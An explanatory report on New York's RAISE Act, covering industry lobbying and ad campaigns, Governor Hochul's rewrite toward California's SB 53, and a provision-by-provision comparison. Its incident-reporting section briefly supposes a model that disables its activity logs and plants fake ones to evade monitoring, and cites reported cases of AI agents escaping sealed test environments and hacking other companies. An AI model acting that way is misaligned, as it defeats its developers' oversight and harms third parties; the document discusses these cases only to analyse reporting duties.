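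The bill passed despite what City & State (2025) called "intense, last-minute lobbying" by tech companies with billionaire backers. According to Open States, the Senate took the bill out of committee, passed it and sent it to the Assembly on June 12, and the Assembly passed it and returned it the same day. The bill's Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. Opponents may have helped narrow the bill, but only one senator voted against it.

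### Requests for a veto

Within a week, the trade groups were asking Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger wrote to her for NetChoice on June 17, and the group publicized the letter the next day in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*. CCIA also called for a veto on June 17. Chamber of Progress sent a veto request, as did Tech:NYC, which represents Google and Meta and issued a public statement against the bill on June 18. The June 9 deletions had not satisfied any of these groups.

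The RAISE Act was one of several bills that the industry wanted Hochul to block. Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) listed two others, one restricting the use of health data and one requiring warnings on online platforms with "addictive" features. Civil rights advocates supported these measures.

Opponents had reason to hope for a veto, because Hochul had blocked earlier efforts to restrict AI, Bloomberg Law reported in August, and she had not said publicly what she would do with this bill. But by October, insiders told Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, especially now that California had enacted SB 53. They were more worried that industry pressure would weaken the bill.

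In November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing Hochul to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Even a group that expects a compromise has good reason to demand a veto, because the governor may settle somewhere between that demand and the bill as written.

### The American Innovators Network's campaign

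The American Innovators Network hired lobbyists and advertised to voters. In 2025, it signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms to lobby in Albany and across the state, according to state disclosure records that Transformer examined.

One agreement, with the lobbying firm J Strategies, covered "hyperlocal activation services." The firm would recruit people to "champion responsible AI" and use social media, online petitions and community outreach to get others to act.

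The advertising began around the time of the vote. The network spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads from the start of June to early August, and Facebook showed them about 2 million times. It also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, and Google showed them more than 6 million times from late June onward. The network advertised on X as well, where one message read, "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs."

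Some of the Facebook ads led to a form letter that viewers could send to Governor Hochul's office. An American Innovators Network petition, written before the final version of the bill appeared, asked people to tell lawmakers to oppose three AI bills. A later page from the network dealt only with the RAISE Act and asked people to tell Hochul to veto it.

Both pages had a form requesting a phone number and consent to recurring text messages, including automated ones. In the weeks before Hochul's decision, the network sent New Yorkers many texts warning that the bill would destroy jobs, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Gounardes joked to the outlet that, judging by the ads and texts, the bill would leave children with no more ice cream.

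The Public Press also says the network spent $100,000 on digital advertising in those final weeks. That figure seems to come from Transformer, which published it in October and counted ads from June onward. The network may well have bought more ads in December, but the $100,000 figure is not evidence that it did.

The Public Press also wrongly names Leading the Future, the super PAC that later attacked Bores, as the group behind an "astroturf" campaign to "champion responsible AI." Astroturf is paid activity made to look like spontaneous public support. The phrase "champion responsible AI" matches the American Innovators Network's contract with J Strategies, as Transformer had reported. Andreessen Horowitz backed both the network and the super PAC, which makes them easy to confuse.

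It is only partly fair to call the network's work "astroturf." The network disclosed on its petition that it had paid for it, though the petition did not mention Andreessen Horowitz. The plan to recruit local supporters is closer to the usual meaning of the word, because an aide who opens a constituent's letter cannot tell whether a hired firm prompted it. Some of the people who sent letters presumably worked at startups and feared the bill, but the network had wrongly told them on its page that every startup would eventually fall under it.

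Transformer put the network's total spending against AI regulation in New York at $300,000 or more. The contracts and ads add up to about $370,000, but some of the contract money may have paid for the ads. Both figures are far below the roughly $8 million the super PAC later spent against Bores in the election. Still, Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying this intense since social media companies fought his child safety bill two years earlier.

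### The AI Alliance's ads and its university members

The AI Alliance started advertising on November 23, less than a month before Hochul signed the bill. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, cites figures from Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to these figures, the alliance had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000, and the ads may have reached more than two million people.

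The ads, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", warned that the bill would slow a technology sector that supports 400,000 jobs in the state. In June the alliance had given legislators a more specific argument, that the release rules would make it hard to publish open models. The ads mostly replaced this with a general warning about jobs, which was easier to fit into an ad and much harder to check.

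The alliance's members include many universities and companies such as Intel, Oracle and Uber. Field asked nine of the universities, or their engineering schools, whether they knew they had been "inadvertently part of" an ad campaign against the bill. The nine were New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, Penn Engineering and Yale Engineering. Eight did not respond. Northeastern replied but had no comment ready before The Verge published the article.

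The article's headline overstates the evidence by calling universities "part of the push" against the bill. Field did not report that any university had paid for the ads, approved them or known about them, and a university's failure to answer a reporter does not confirm that it did. But their membership gave the alliance academic standing, and none of the nine disowned the ads when they had the chance.

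Field also described ties between universities and AI companies, such as Northeastern's agreement to give 50,000 students, faculty and staff access to Anthropic's Claude. These ties explain little about the ads, because Field did not name Anthropic or OpenAI as a member of the alliance.

### What the filings and ad libraries leave out

Companies that lobby New York's government must disclose it in filings with the state's ethics and lobbying commission. Several large tech companies had raised their spending on AI lobbying in New York since 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), which drew on these filings. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the bill.

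Registration shows that a company is lobbying, but not its position on a bill. Anthropic had taken no official position on the RAISE Act when the bill passed. In California, it spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53 and eventually endorsed the law, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The filings also don't show how much a company spent on any one bill, because a company reports what it paid its lobbyists and lists the bills they worked on without dividing the money by bill. The money that Alphabet and Meta spent on what Bloomberg Government called "bills like the RAISE Act" could therefore have paid for a good deal of work on other AI measures.

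Trade groups make the totals even harder to interpret. Google and Meta could each oppose the bill through their own lobbyists and through more than one trade group. Andreessen Horowitz worked through the American Innovators Network, whose contracts appear under the network's name. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, whose election spending appears in federal filings, not New York's.

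On the day Hochul signed the bill, Gounardes's office announced a victory over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The amounts that Transformer and Field itemized for the American Innovators Network and the AI Alliance total about $400,000. Including the large companies' own lobbyists could bring the total into the millions, but the claim is unproven because their filings would not show how much of that money concerned the RAISE Act.

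Ad libraries record advertising in more detail, but they also have gaps. Meta's library gives ranges instead of exact sums, so the estimates for Facebook are loose. X provides no spending data, and no public library covers text messages. A "view" means only that an ad appeared on a screen, so the Google ads' 6 million views might represent 6 million people or 600,000 people who were each shown an ad ten times. None of these records shows how many viewers then wrote to the governor.

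### The campaign for the bill

The bill also had a broad coalition of supporters. Transformer lists labor groups, startups, investors and prominent AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Startups and investors were therefore on both sides, which undercuts the American Innovators Network's claim to speak for all of "Little Tech."

As the bill moved through the legislature, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about it were in favor, the San Francisco Public Press reported. This suggests that supporters had no trouble being heard in Albany, at least before the vote, although Bores had complained that opponents' money "drowned out" the debate. The count is a crude measure, because it treats the trade groups' letter of May 12, which had nine signatories, the same as a letter from one person. It also leaves out phone calls, meetings and the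 later requests for a veto.

Supporters kept writing to Governor Hochul after the legislature passed the bill. Several groups sent her a joint letter on November 17, and supporters circulated a form letter for individuals to send. On December 12, three days after the bill reached her desk, more than 150 parents urged her to sign it without changes. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, organized the parents' letter with the group ParentsTogether. Some of the parents had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media.

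The parents argued that social media companies had known their products harmed young people and chosen to do nothing, and that regulation had come too late. They wanted the state to require testing and disclosure before AI companies did the same. They added that a company confident in its products would welcome the chance to prove them safe.

Their letter also misdescribed the bill. The parents overstated its protection of children when they wrote that a company would have to hold back a model that encouraged self-harm in minors. The release ban covered only risks of critical harm, and a chatbot that drove one child to suicide would have fallen far short of that threshold. The parents also made the bill look narrower than it was by writing that it applied to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, when the threshold was $100 million in total.

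The American Innovators Network was closer to the truth when it wrote that the law would "have little impact on the safety of kids," since the bill was about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. The parents had a stronger case when they wrote that a developer could keep the discovery of an extreme danger secret, because the bill's reporting duties addressed that risk.

Hochul did not sign the bill on the terms the parents had asked for, but the next day the Tech Oversight Project (2025) applauded the signing as a "key victory" over Big Tech.

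Supporters also cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. In *NEW POLL*, the pollster Matthew Shelter reported that 60% of voters believed the act would make families safer and 9% believed it would not. Shelter was himself an advocate for the bill. He used the results to urge legislators to pass it and predicted that voters would reward them.

Transformer and the San Francisco Public Press repeated the 84% figure without naming the poll's sponsor or quoting the question. Both details matter because few voters were likely to have heard of the RAISE Act before an interviewer described it. Almost anyone might approve of making the largest AI companies write safety plans. A question that also mentioned the opponents' warnings about jobs would probably have drawn less support.

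Shelter's own numbers suggest that some of the support was shallow. 84% backed the bill and 60% thought it would make families safer, so at least 24% backed it without thinking it would.

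## What did Governor Hochul change, and what did the sponsors keep?

Governor Hochul replaced most of the RAISE Act with the text of California's SB 53. The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a state office with the power to write rules. They lost the ban on unreasonably risky releases, full coverage of labs that spend heavily but earn little, and most of the duty to report dangerous incidents before anyone is hurt.

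### The December negotiation

Hochul sent legislators her changes on December 9, 2025, the day the bill formally reached her, a person familiar with the talks told Axios. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that she had crossed out the whole bill and substituted SB 53 almost word for word, citing two people who had read the document. Both thought the changes watered down the bill, and Hochul's spokesperson would not discuss the details, so the early accounts came mostly from critics.

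Those accounts differ on the duty to report security incidents. Axios's source listed it among the deletions, while Lapowsky wrote that it would survive but apply only after harm had occurred. Lapowsky's version fits better with City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), which describes a 15-day reporting deadline in the proposal.

The proposal apparently went further than Tech:NYC, a trade group that opposed the bill, had asked. Lapowsky's sources said that the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that Hochul's draft did not reflect those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

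One source described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." City & State likewise described a stalemate in which Hochul treated her draft as her best offer and legislators were unwilling to weaken the bill that much. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState. Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that her office had insisted on using California's approach, and that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view." The sponsors ended up bargaining for additions to California's SB 53 instead of defending their own text clause by clause, so any of their provisions they didn't win back were dropped.

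Hochul signed the bill on December 19, one day before her deadline. In an accompanying memorandum, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement on certain clarifications, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment went beyond clarification and repealed the entire article.

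Gounardes said that day, in an announcement on the New York State Senate site, that "the new law" created an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The bill Hochul had just signed did not create that office. It still contained the release ban and the $10 million fines, which would remain until lawmakers passed the chapter amendment.

### How the amendment passed, and when it takes effect

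Lawmakers introduced the Assembly version, A9449, on January 6, 2026, and Gounardes introduced the Senate version, S8828, on January 8. That same day, Governor Newsom told Californians that New York had "adopted our approach," the Public Press reported.

The amendment met almost no resistance. The Senate Rules Committee approved it 19–0 on January 20, according to PolicyRisk's log, and the full Senate passed it 58–1 eight days later. The Assembly substituted the Senate bill for its own and passed it on March 11, but it did not reach Hochul until March 20, a day after the June 2025 text was due to take effect. She signed it a week later as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

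The amendment moved the start date to January 1, 2027, and that date still stood in mid-November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quoted the statute two days after the state's registration portal opened, and the statute's thresholds and reporting deadline matched those Hochul had signed in March. Chip Dispatch introduced its article on the portal by saying that the act "takes effect," but only registration had begun. In September, Hochul mentioned an AI "kill switch" as something the state might investigate, but her remark did not change the law.

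### The versions compared

The table draws on the texts of both New York versions and on the copy of California's statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The column for Hochul's first proposal relies on the press accounts.

| Subject | June 2025 text | Hochul's first proposal | Amended law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal | Same as the proposal |
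| Release ban | Yes, for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None | None |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and lesser events that show an increased risk of it | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Certain actual harms, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger |
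| Detail required | Testing procedure "in detail," plus test records that outsiders could repeat | How the developer "approaches" risks | "In detail," how the developer "handles" risks | How the developer "approaches" risks |
| Distilled models | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
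| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and homeland security officials | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No new office; reports go to the existing Office of Emergency Services |

Summaries by lawyers can make the rewrite look smaller than it was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists three changes to the act (narrower coverage, lower fines and a later start) and describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That description fits the duty to publish a safety plan, but the list omits the release ban, the rule on distilled models and the new definition of an incident.

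### A lab with high costs and no revenue

Suppose an independent lab with no revenue raises $2 billion from investors, spends $400 million on computing for the final training run of one frontier model, and releases the model for free.

Under the June 2025 text, this lab would have counted as a large developer and been subject to every duty in the act. If the release had created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million and asked a court to block the release.

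The amended law copies SB 53's two tiers. "Frontier developers" pass the computing threshold, and "large frontier developers" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The lab falls into the lower tier. When it releases the model, it must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework, publish the results of any risk assessment or register with the state.

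Even these lighter duties have little force, because the violations section of the amended text from the New York State Senate authorizes fines only when a "large frontier developer" breaks the rules. If a smaller lab hid a fatal incident, the attorney general could not fine it under the act. The state could try to rely on other New York laws, which the act leaves in place. SB 53 has the same gap.

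The revenue test includes a company's affiliates, so a lab with no sales would still count as large if its parent company had enough revenue, but not if it were independent, however capable its model. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first reached $500 million during 2027 would not be subject to the full duties until January 2028.

MultiState concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is probably true of today's leaders, most of which have far more than $500 million in revenue. The difference matters for a well-funded newcomer such as Safe Superintelligence, which Transformer believed was training large models without revenue. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

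The amended law covers some models that the June 2025 text did not. It dropped the requirement that a model's training cost more than $100 million, and it counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 threshold. If a company with billions in revenue trained such a model for $60 million and had no costlier models, the amended law would cover it in full, while the June 2025 text would not have covered it.

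### Distilled models and Chinese developers

Hochul's proposal dropped the clause on distilled models, and the sponsors did not get it restored. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. A large developer that releases a distilled model below that threshold does not have to publish a transparency report for it.

One of Lapowsky's sources said that the governor's office had "just let China off the hook," because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models by distillation. The charge is overstated, since the New York State Senate's final June print imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, including distilled ones. It would not have covered a foreign developer that had made only a few cheap distilled models. The revenue test may matter more.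 City & State noted that Chinese AI companies tend to have lower revenues than American ones, so a Chinese lab could exceed the old spending threshold and still fall below the new revenue threshold.

### Safety plans without a release ban

The amended law drops the release ban and the duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against critical harm. Instead, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them, applies protections and considers the results when deciding whether to release a model.

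Lapowsky wrote that nothing in the new language stops a company from releasing a model that fails its own safety tests. That is correct unless the company's framework rules out such a release, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. For example, if the framework rules out releasing any model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, and the company releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. But the company can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

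This change removes the bill's vaguest and most demanding rule, so companies no longer need to work out what "unreasonable risk" means. But each company now decides how much risk is too much, and companies that make stricter promises face greater legal exposure.

The sponsors did strengthen the framework requirement. California's SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the amended New York law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company might meet the California wording with a statement of principles, such as a commitment to rigorous testing before release. New York's wording calls for the company to describe which tests it runs and what it does when a model fails. The attorney general can fine a company for publishing a document that does not comply, so the added words give the state grounds to reject a vague one. The act does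 not define "in detail," so a court may have to decide how much detail is enough.

The rewrite also changed who can see developers' safety information. The June 2025 text let state officials see a nearly unredacted safety protocol on request. The amended law requires a company to keep the redacted material for five years but gives the state no explicit right to read it. However, it requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, whereas the June 2025 text required it only to keep its test results on file.

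### Stolen weights that have not yet hurt anyone

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a large developer's newest model, and the company discovers the theft on a Monday. Nobody has been hurt, but the company's own tests have shown that without its safeguards, which the hackers can remove, the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The June 2025 text counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." The company's test results would almost certainly have met that condition, so it would have had to notify the attorney general and homeland security officials by Thursday. The duty depended on that condition, although The Public Press described it as unconditional. If the tests had found no dangerous abilities even without the safeguards, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

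Under the amended law, a theft of model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury." The company therefore doesn't have to report the theft on Thursday, or at any time before someone is hurt. One injury is enough to require a report, since the 50-person threshold does not apply to this clause. But the company might never learn of the injury or connect it to the theft, because the thieves would be running the model on their own computers.

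The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not solve the problem because it applies only when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. Read literally, the rule would apply only after someone had been hurt, if others were still in danger. The company could know that the thieves were planning an attack and still have no duty to report under the act.

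A company could still have to report stolen weights to the state. If its published framework promised such reports, it would have to keep that promise. The new office could also try to require them by regulation, since the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A developer might object that the office cannot use a rule to undo a definition the legislature deliberately narrowed.

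The December deal reopened a loophole that the sponsors had deliberately closed. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the Public Press that they had written the original clause on stolen weights to close the loophole in California's law, because they saw theft as enough of a red flag on its own.

### Was early warning lost?

The Public Press concluded that the rewrite eliminated the law's preventive power, and that companies would have to report only incidents that later led to deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. The conclusion about reporting is right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which require actual harm: a breach of model weights that injures someone, a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true.

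The fourth kind covers a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report the episode if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if it causes no harm. Suppose a company finds that a model it uses internally has been switching off its activity logs and inserting fake ones, and that the model is capable of serious cyberattacks. The company would probably have to tell the state within 72 hours. The rule excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so companies can run such tests without reporting every deception they provoke.

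The Public Press acknowledged that the law kept some advance reporting, but objected that a company would first have to predict a disaster's scale accurately. The law only requires the company to judge whether an episode made a very large disaster materially more likely, and the June 2025 text had required a similar judgment about critical harm.

The fourth category is still much narrower than what it replaced. The June 2025 text covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of a company's controls, whether or not the model had deceived anyone. In September 2026, Spangler reported several cases in which AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Developers would probably have had to report such a case under the June 2025 text if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law does not require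 them to report it if nobody was injured, the losses were modest and the agent had not deceived its developer.

The amended law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The June 2025 text had no such requirement. SB 53 has one, but it lets the developer choose a different schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change. These summaries could warn the state of a growing danger before a model is released, but they depend on what the company chose to assess, and one could arrive many weeks after an incident.

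The law also replaced the term "critical harm" with SB 53's "catastrophic risk," which has a lower casualty threshold. The new definition adds cyberattacks and models that evade human control, but excludes lawful federal government activity and information already publicly available in a similar form. Although companies have to report fewer of the warning signs, they must plan for a somewhat wider range of disasters.

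The sponsors did improve the timing of reports. Hochul's proposal gave companies 15 days and, according to City & State, required a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. The final deadline is 72 hours from when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot put off reporting until a long internal investigation ends.

### Smaller fines and a new office

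The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that could face it, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The sponsors won a higher maximum for repeat violations than the governor had proposed. The amendment also dropped the clause that let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply. For a company with billions in revenue, such an order might have mattered more than the fine.

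The new office, named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is the sponsors' largest addition to SB 53. In California, incident reports go to an existing emergency agency, whereas DIGIT will specialize in AI. It will also write regulations and, from 2028, recommend changes to the law in an annual report. Large developers will share its costs. Its powers could make the law considerably stricter, but they depend on future governors and budgets. Little more than three months before enforcement was due to begin, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company.

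The law also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement must identify the company's major owners, and the company must renew it every two years. Neither the June 2025 text nor SB 53 has such a rule. Unlike a licensing agency, the office does not approve models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a company that went unregistered for a year could owe $365,000 in penalties, about a third of the maximum fine for one late incident report.

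Gounardes's announcement also said the deal "expands access to critical safety incident reports," meaning access for government bodies. DIGIT may share the reports with other public agencies, but the amended law exempts the reports from New York's public records law, as Bot Mutiny emphasized. The June 2025 text had no such exemption and required incident reports to go directly to the attorney general. The attorney general still brings the lawsuits but must now rely on DIGIT to pass the reports on.

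### Close to a veto, or the strongest law in the country?

One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto," but was referring to Hochul's first proposal, before the sponsors had won anything back. The largest developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so copying that law in New York would have added little except a second attorney general who could sue them.

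That verdict is too harsh on the final law. A veto would have left New York without DIGIT, the 72-hour deadline or any state rules to fall back on if California repealed SB 53 or a court struck it down. MultiState suggested that New York's law might be easier to defend in court because it applies only to models with some connection to the state. Critics have a stronger case if they compare the final law with the June 2025 text, because the final law dropped the release ban and the duty to report stolen weights, as a veto would have done.

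The Public Press also criticized the amended law as nearly indistinguishable from California's SB 53 in regulatory effect. It estimated that the provisions New York borrowed match California's text by about 95%. The comparison is fairly accurate for what companies must publish, but it understates the differences in reporting and oversight. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), called some of New York's other provisions "a marked departure" from California's.

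Gounardes told City & State that the sponsors had "passed now the strongest law in the country." The only comparable law at the time was SB 53. New York's law is stricter about deadlines, detail, registration and repeat violations, but weaker on whistleblower protection. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) lists employee protections among the provisions New York preserved, but the amended act contains none, so a safety engineer in New York would have to rely on the state's general labor law.

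The claim was therefore defensible in December 2025 as a description of companies' obligations to the state, but not of how the law protects their employees. It may also be out of date, because Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups that law with the other two as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

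Bores made the more modest claim that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety." The law's text supports him, because New York added duties that California lacks. But California's law did set the limit on two points, since none of the additions restricts what a developer may release or extends the full duties to a company that SB 53 treats as small. Gounardes told the Public Press in January that he was happy with where the sponsors had ended up, but that they might come back and try to fix what they had conceded.

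## Did industry pressure cause the rewrite?

AI companies wanted New York to adopt something close to California's SB 53, and Governor Hochul's rewrite gave them most of it. It is much harder to show that their pressure caused the rewrite. The evidence is mainly timing, fundraising and the opinions of people who preferred the original bill, and Hochul had other reasons to copy California.

### What the industry wanted and what it got

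The industry's wishes are well documented. Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, publicly argued that New York should match California. If it did, she said in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), "we've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs." For those who had wanted a veto, such as Andreessen Horowitz and NetChoice, the rewrite was second best.

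It is also clear that the industry got most of these changes, although the sponsors secured a few provisions stricter than SB 53.

Some accounts say that lobbying caused the changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that tech and AI lobbyists "were able to negotiate changes" by arguing that state laws should be uniform. Berman and Oberfield, two New York lawyers, likewise wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) that companies had aggressively pressed views that led the governor to temper the bill. Both accounts may be right, but neither identifies a meeting, a draft or an official's account that would prove it. The lobbyists could also have gotten a favorable result because Hochul already agreed with them.

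Gounardes gave the best account of the pressure from a named source. While negotiating the chapter amendment, he told the San Francisco Public Press, "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community," meaning venture capitalists. He said that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups took a "tag-team approach" to publishing material that disparaged the bill. But he was describing pressure on the sponsors, who were resisting the rewrite. The pressure could not have caused the rewrite unless it influenced Hochul, and Gounardes said only that her office insisted on California's approach and would not accept the sponsors' view.

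### Fundraisers on both sides

Hochul was raising money for her 2026 reelection campaign while the bill awaited her decision, with help from both supporters and opponents of the bill. On October 3, 2025, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser for her that drew AI experts and software engineers and raised nearly $250,000. Hochul also traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future. The Public Press cites The New York Times for both accounts. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, wrote in December that Conway had opposed the bill for months and that he and Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

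Conway was also helping to pay for the campaign against Bores. Between October 15 and December 31, Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that ran the ads, according to NOTUS. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) records $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, so the Public Press's description of Conway as a "principal backer" of the super PAC seems too strong.

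Supporters of the bill helped Hochul raise money two months before an opponent reportedly did so on the San Francisco trip. The trip looks suspicious because she weakened the bill shortly afterward, but the bill's supporters were also major donors. LittleSis, a research group that tracks the political ties of wealthy people and companies, examined the donations that Hochul's campaign reported from mid-July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It lists 14 people with ties to Anthropic, AI safety research or effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI disasters. They gave $195,000 in total. Executives and employees of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Meta itself, gave about $40,000.

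These figures would suggest a better result for the bill's supporters if donations had decided the matter. They cannot settle the question, however, because LittleSis identified the donors of only about two-thirds of the money. Its published list omits Conway, whom Dayen describes as a recent donor. Neither Dayen nor the Public Press says how much the San Francisco trip raised, so it can't be compared with the October fundraiser. The filing also would not show money given earlier or promised for later.

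The technology donors that LittleSis identified together gave Hochul at least $270,500, about 5% of the $5.3 million she raised in those six months. Real estate gave more than twice as much. These figures make it less likely that she depended on AI money, but modest sums may still buy attention. LittleSis notes that Broadway producers gave Hochul more than $243,000 before she proposed adding $150 million to a theater tax credit. Bores's guests gave about as much as the producers, and their bill was rewritten. Neither the timing of the producers' donations nor the San Francisco trip proves that Hochul traded policy for money.

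Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges bills on their merits. Almost any governor's office would say this, so the denial is weak evidence. It also covers only donations, not whether Hochul feared super PAC spending against her or whether lobbyists had persuaded her.

Dayen's sources offered a more cynical explanation, that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much money as possible from both sides. The delay did give her that opportunity, but New York governors routinely leave contentious bills until December, so she would probably have waited even without any fundraisers.

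### The ad in December

Leading the Future began running its first ad against Bores in the week of December 8, more than six months before the primary and less than two weeks before Hochul's deadline. The ad attacked the RAISE Act by name. Lapowsky wrote that the timing suggested the super PAC might also have been trying to influence the governor. One person who had reviewed Hochul's changes said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

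Bores told Rolling Stone, in an interview that Fox News quotes, that he had suspected the campaign was "a message to the governor" and that its backers wanted Hochul to fear becoming their next target. Route Fifty also raised the possibility that unhappy tech billionaires would turn on her in an election year.

The ad's timing is decent evidence of what the super PAC intended, though campaigns also run early ads simply to define a candidate before most voters have heard of him. It is weak evidence that the ad influenced Hochul, because she sent legislators her rewrite on Tuesday, December 9, at most a day or two after the ad appeared and possibly before it. People close to the bill had also feared since October that industry pressure would weaken it, and Transformer had singled out some of the provisions Hochul later cut.

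The threat was older than the ad. Leading the Future's filing shows that the super PAC had received all $50.1 million of its 2025 contributions by September 12, and it named Bores as a target in November. Hochul therefore had time to consider what the group might do to her before she drafted anything. *As She Raises Millions, Hochul Isn’t Saying Who She’s Meeting With* (Bragg 2026), published by New York Focus, reports that millions of dollars in outside spending had helped her Republican opponent in 2022. But Leading the Future focused mainly on races for Congress, and Hochul was not an easy target. She had more than $20 million on hand in January, according to Bragg, and a poll cited by LittleSis gave her a 20-point lead.

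In the week after the ad appeared, Hochul made concessions to the bill's sponsors, though she could have held to her first offer or vetoed the bill. This also counts against the idea that fear of the super PAC controlled her decision. But she still refused to restore the release ban, so fear may have been one of several influences.

### Why Hochul might have copied California anyway

Hochul often demands chapter amendments, so her demand for one here needs no special explanation. Her record also suggests that she would have been wary of the bill even without pressure from a super PAC. By early August 2025, before Leading the Future launched, she had blocked earlier efforts to restrict AI, according to Bloomberg Law. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her long practice of balancing progressive policies with those that industry supports.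 That December, she signed limits on how government agencies use AI but rejected a health data privacy bill.

This record makes a compromise unsurprising, but it does not explain why Hochul replaced the entire bill with California's law. She gave two reasons for her changes. She objected in her approval message that the bill was not specific enough. In her announcement, she said building on California's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states," Axios reported.

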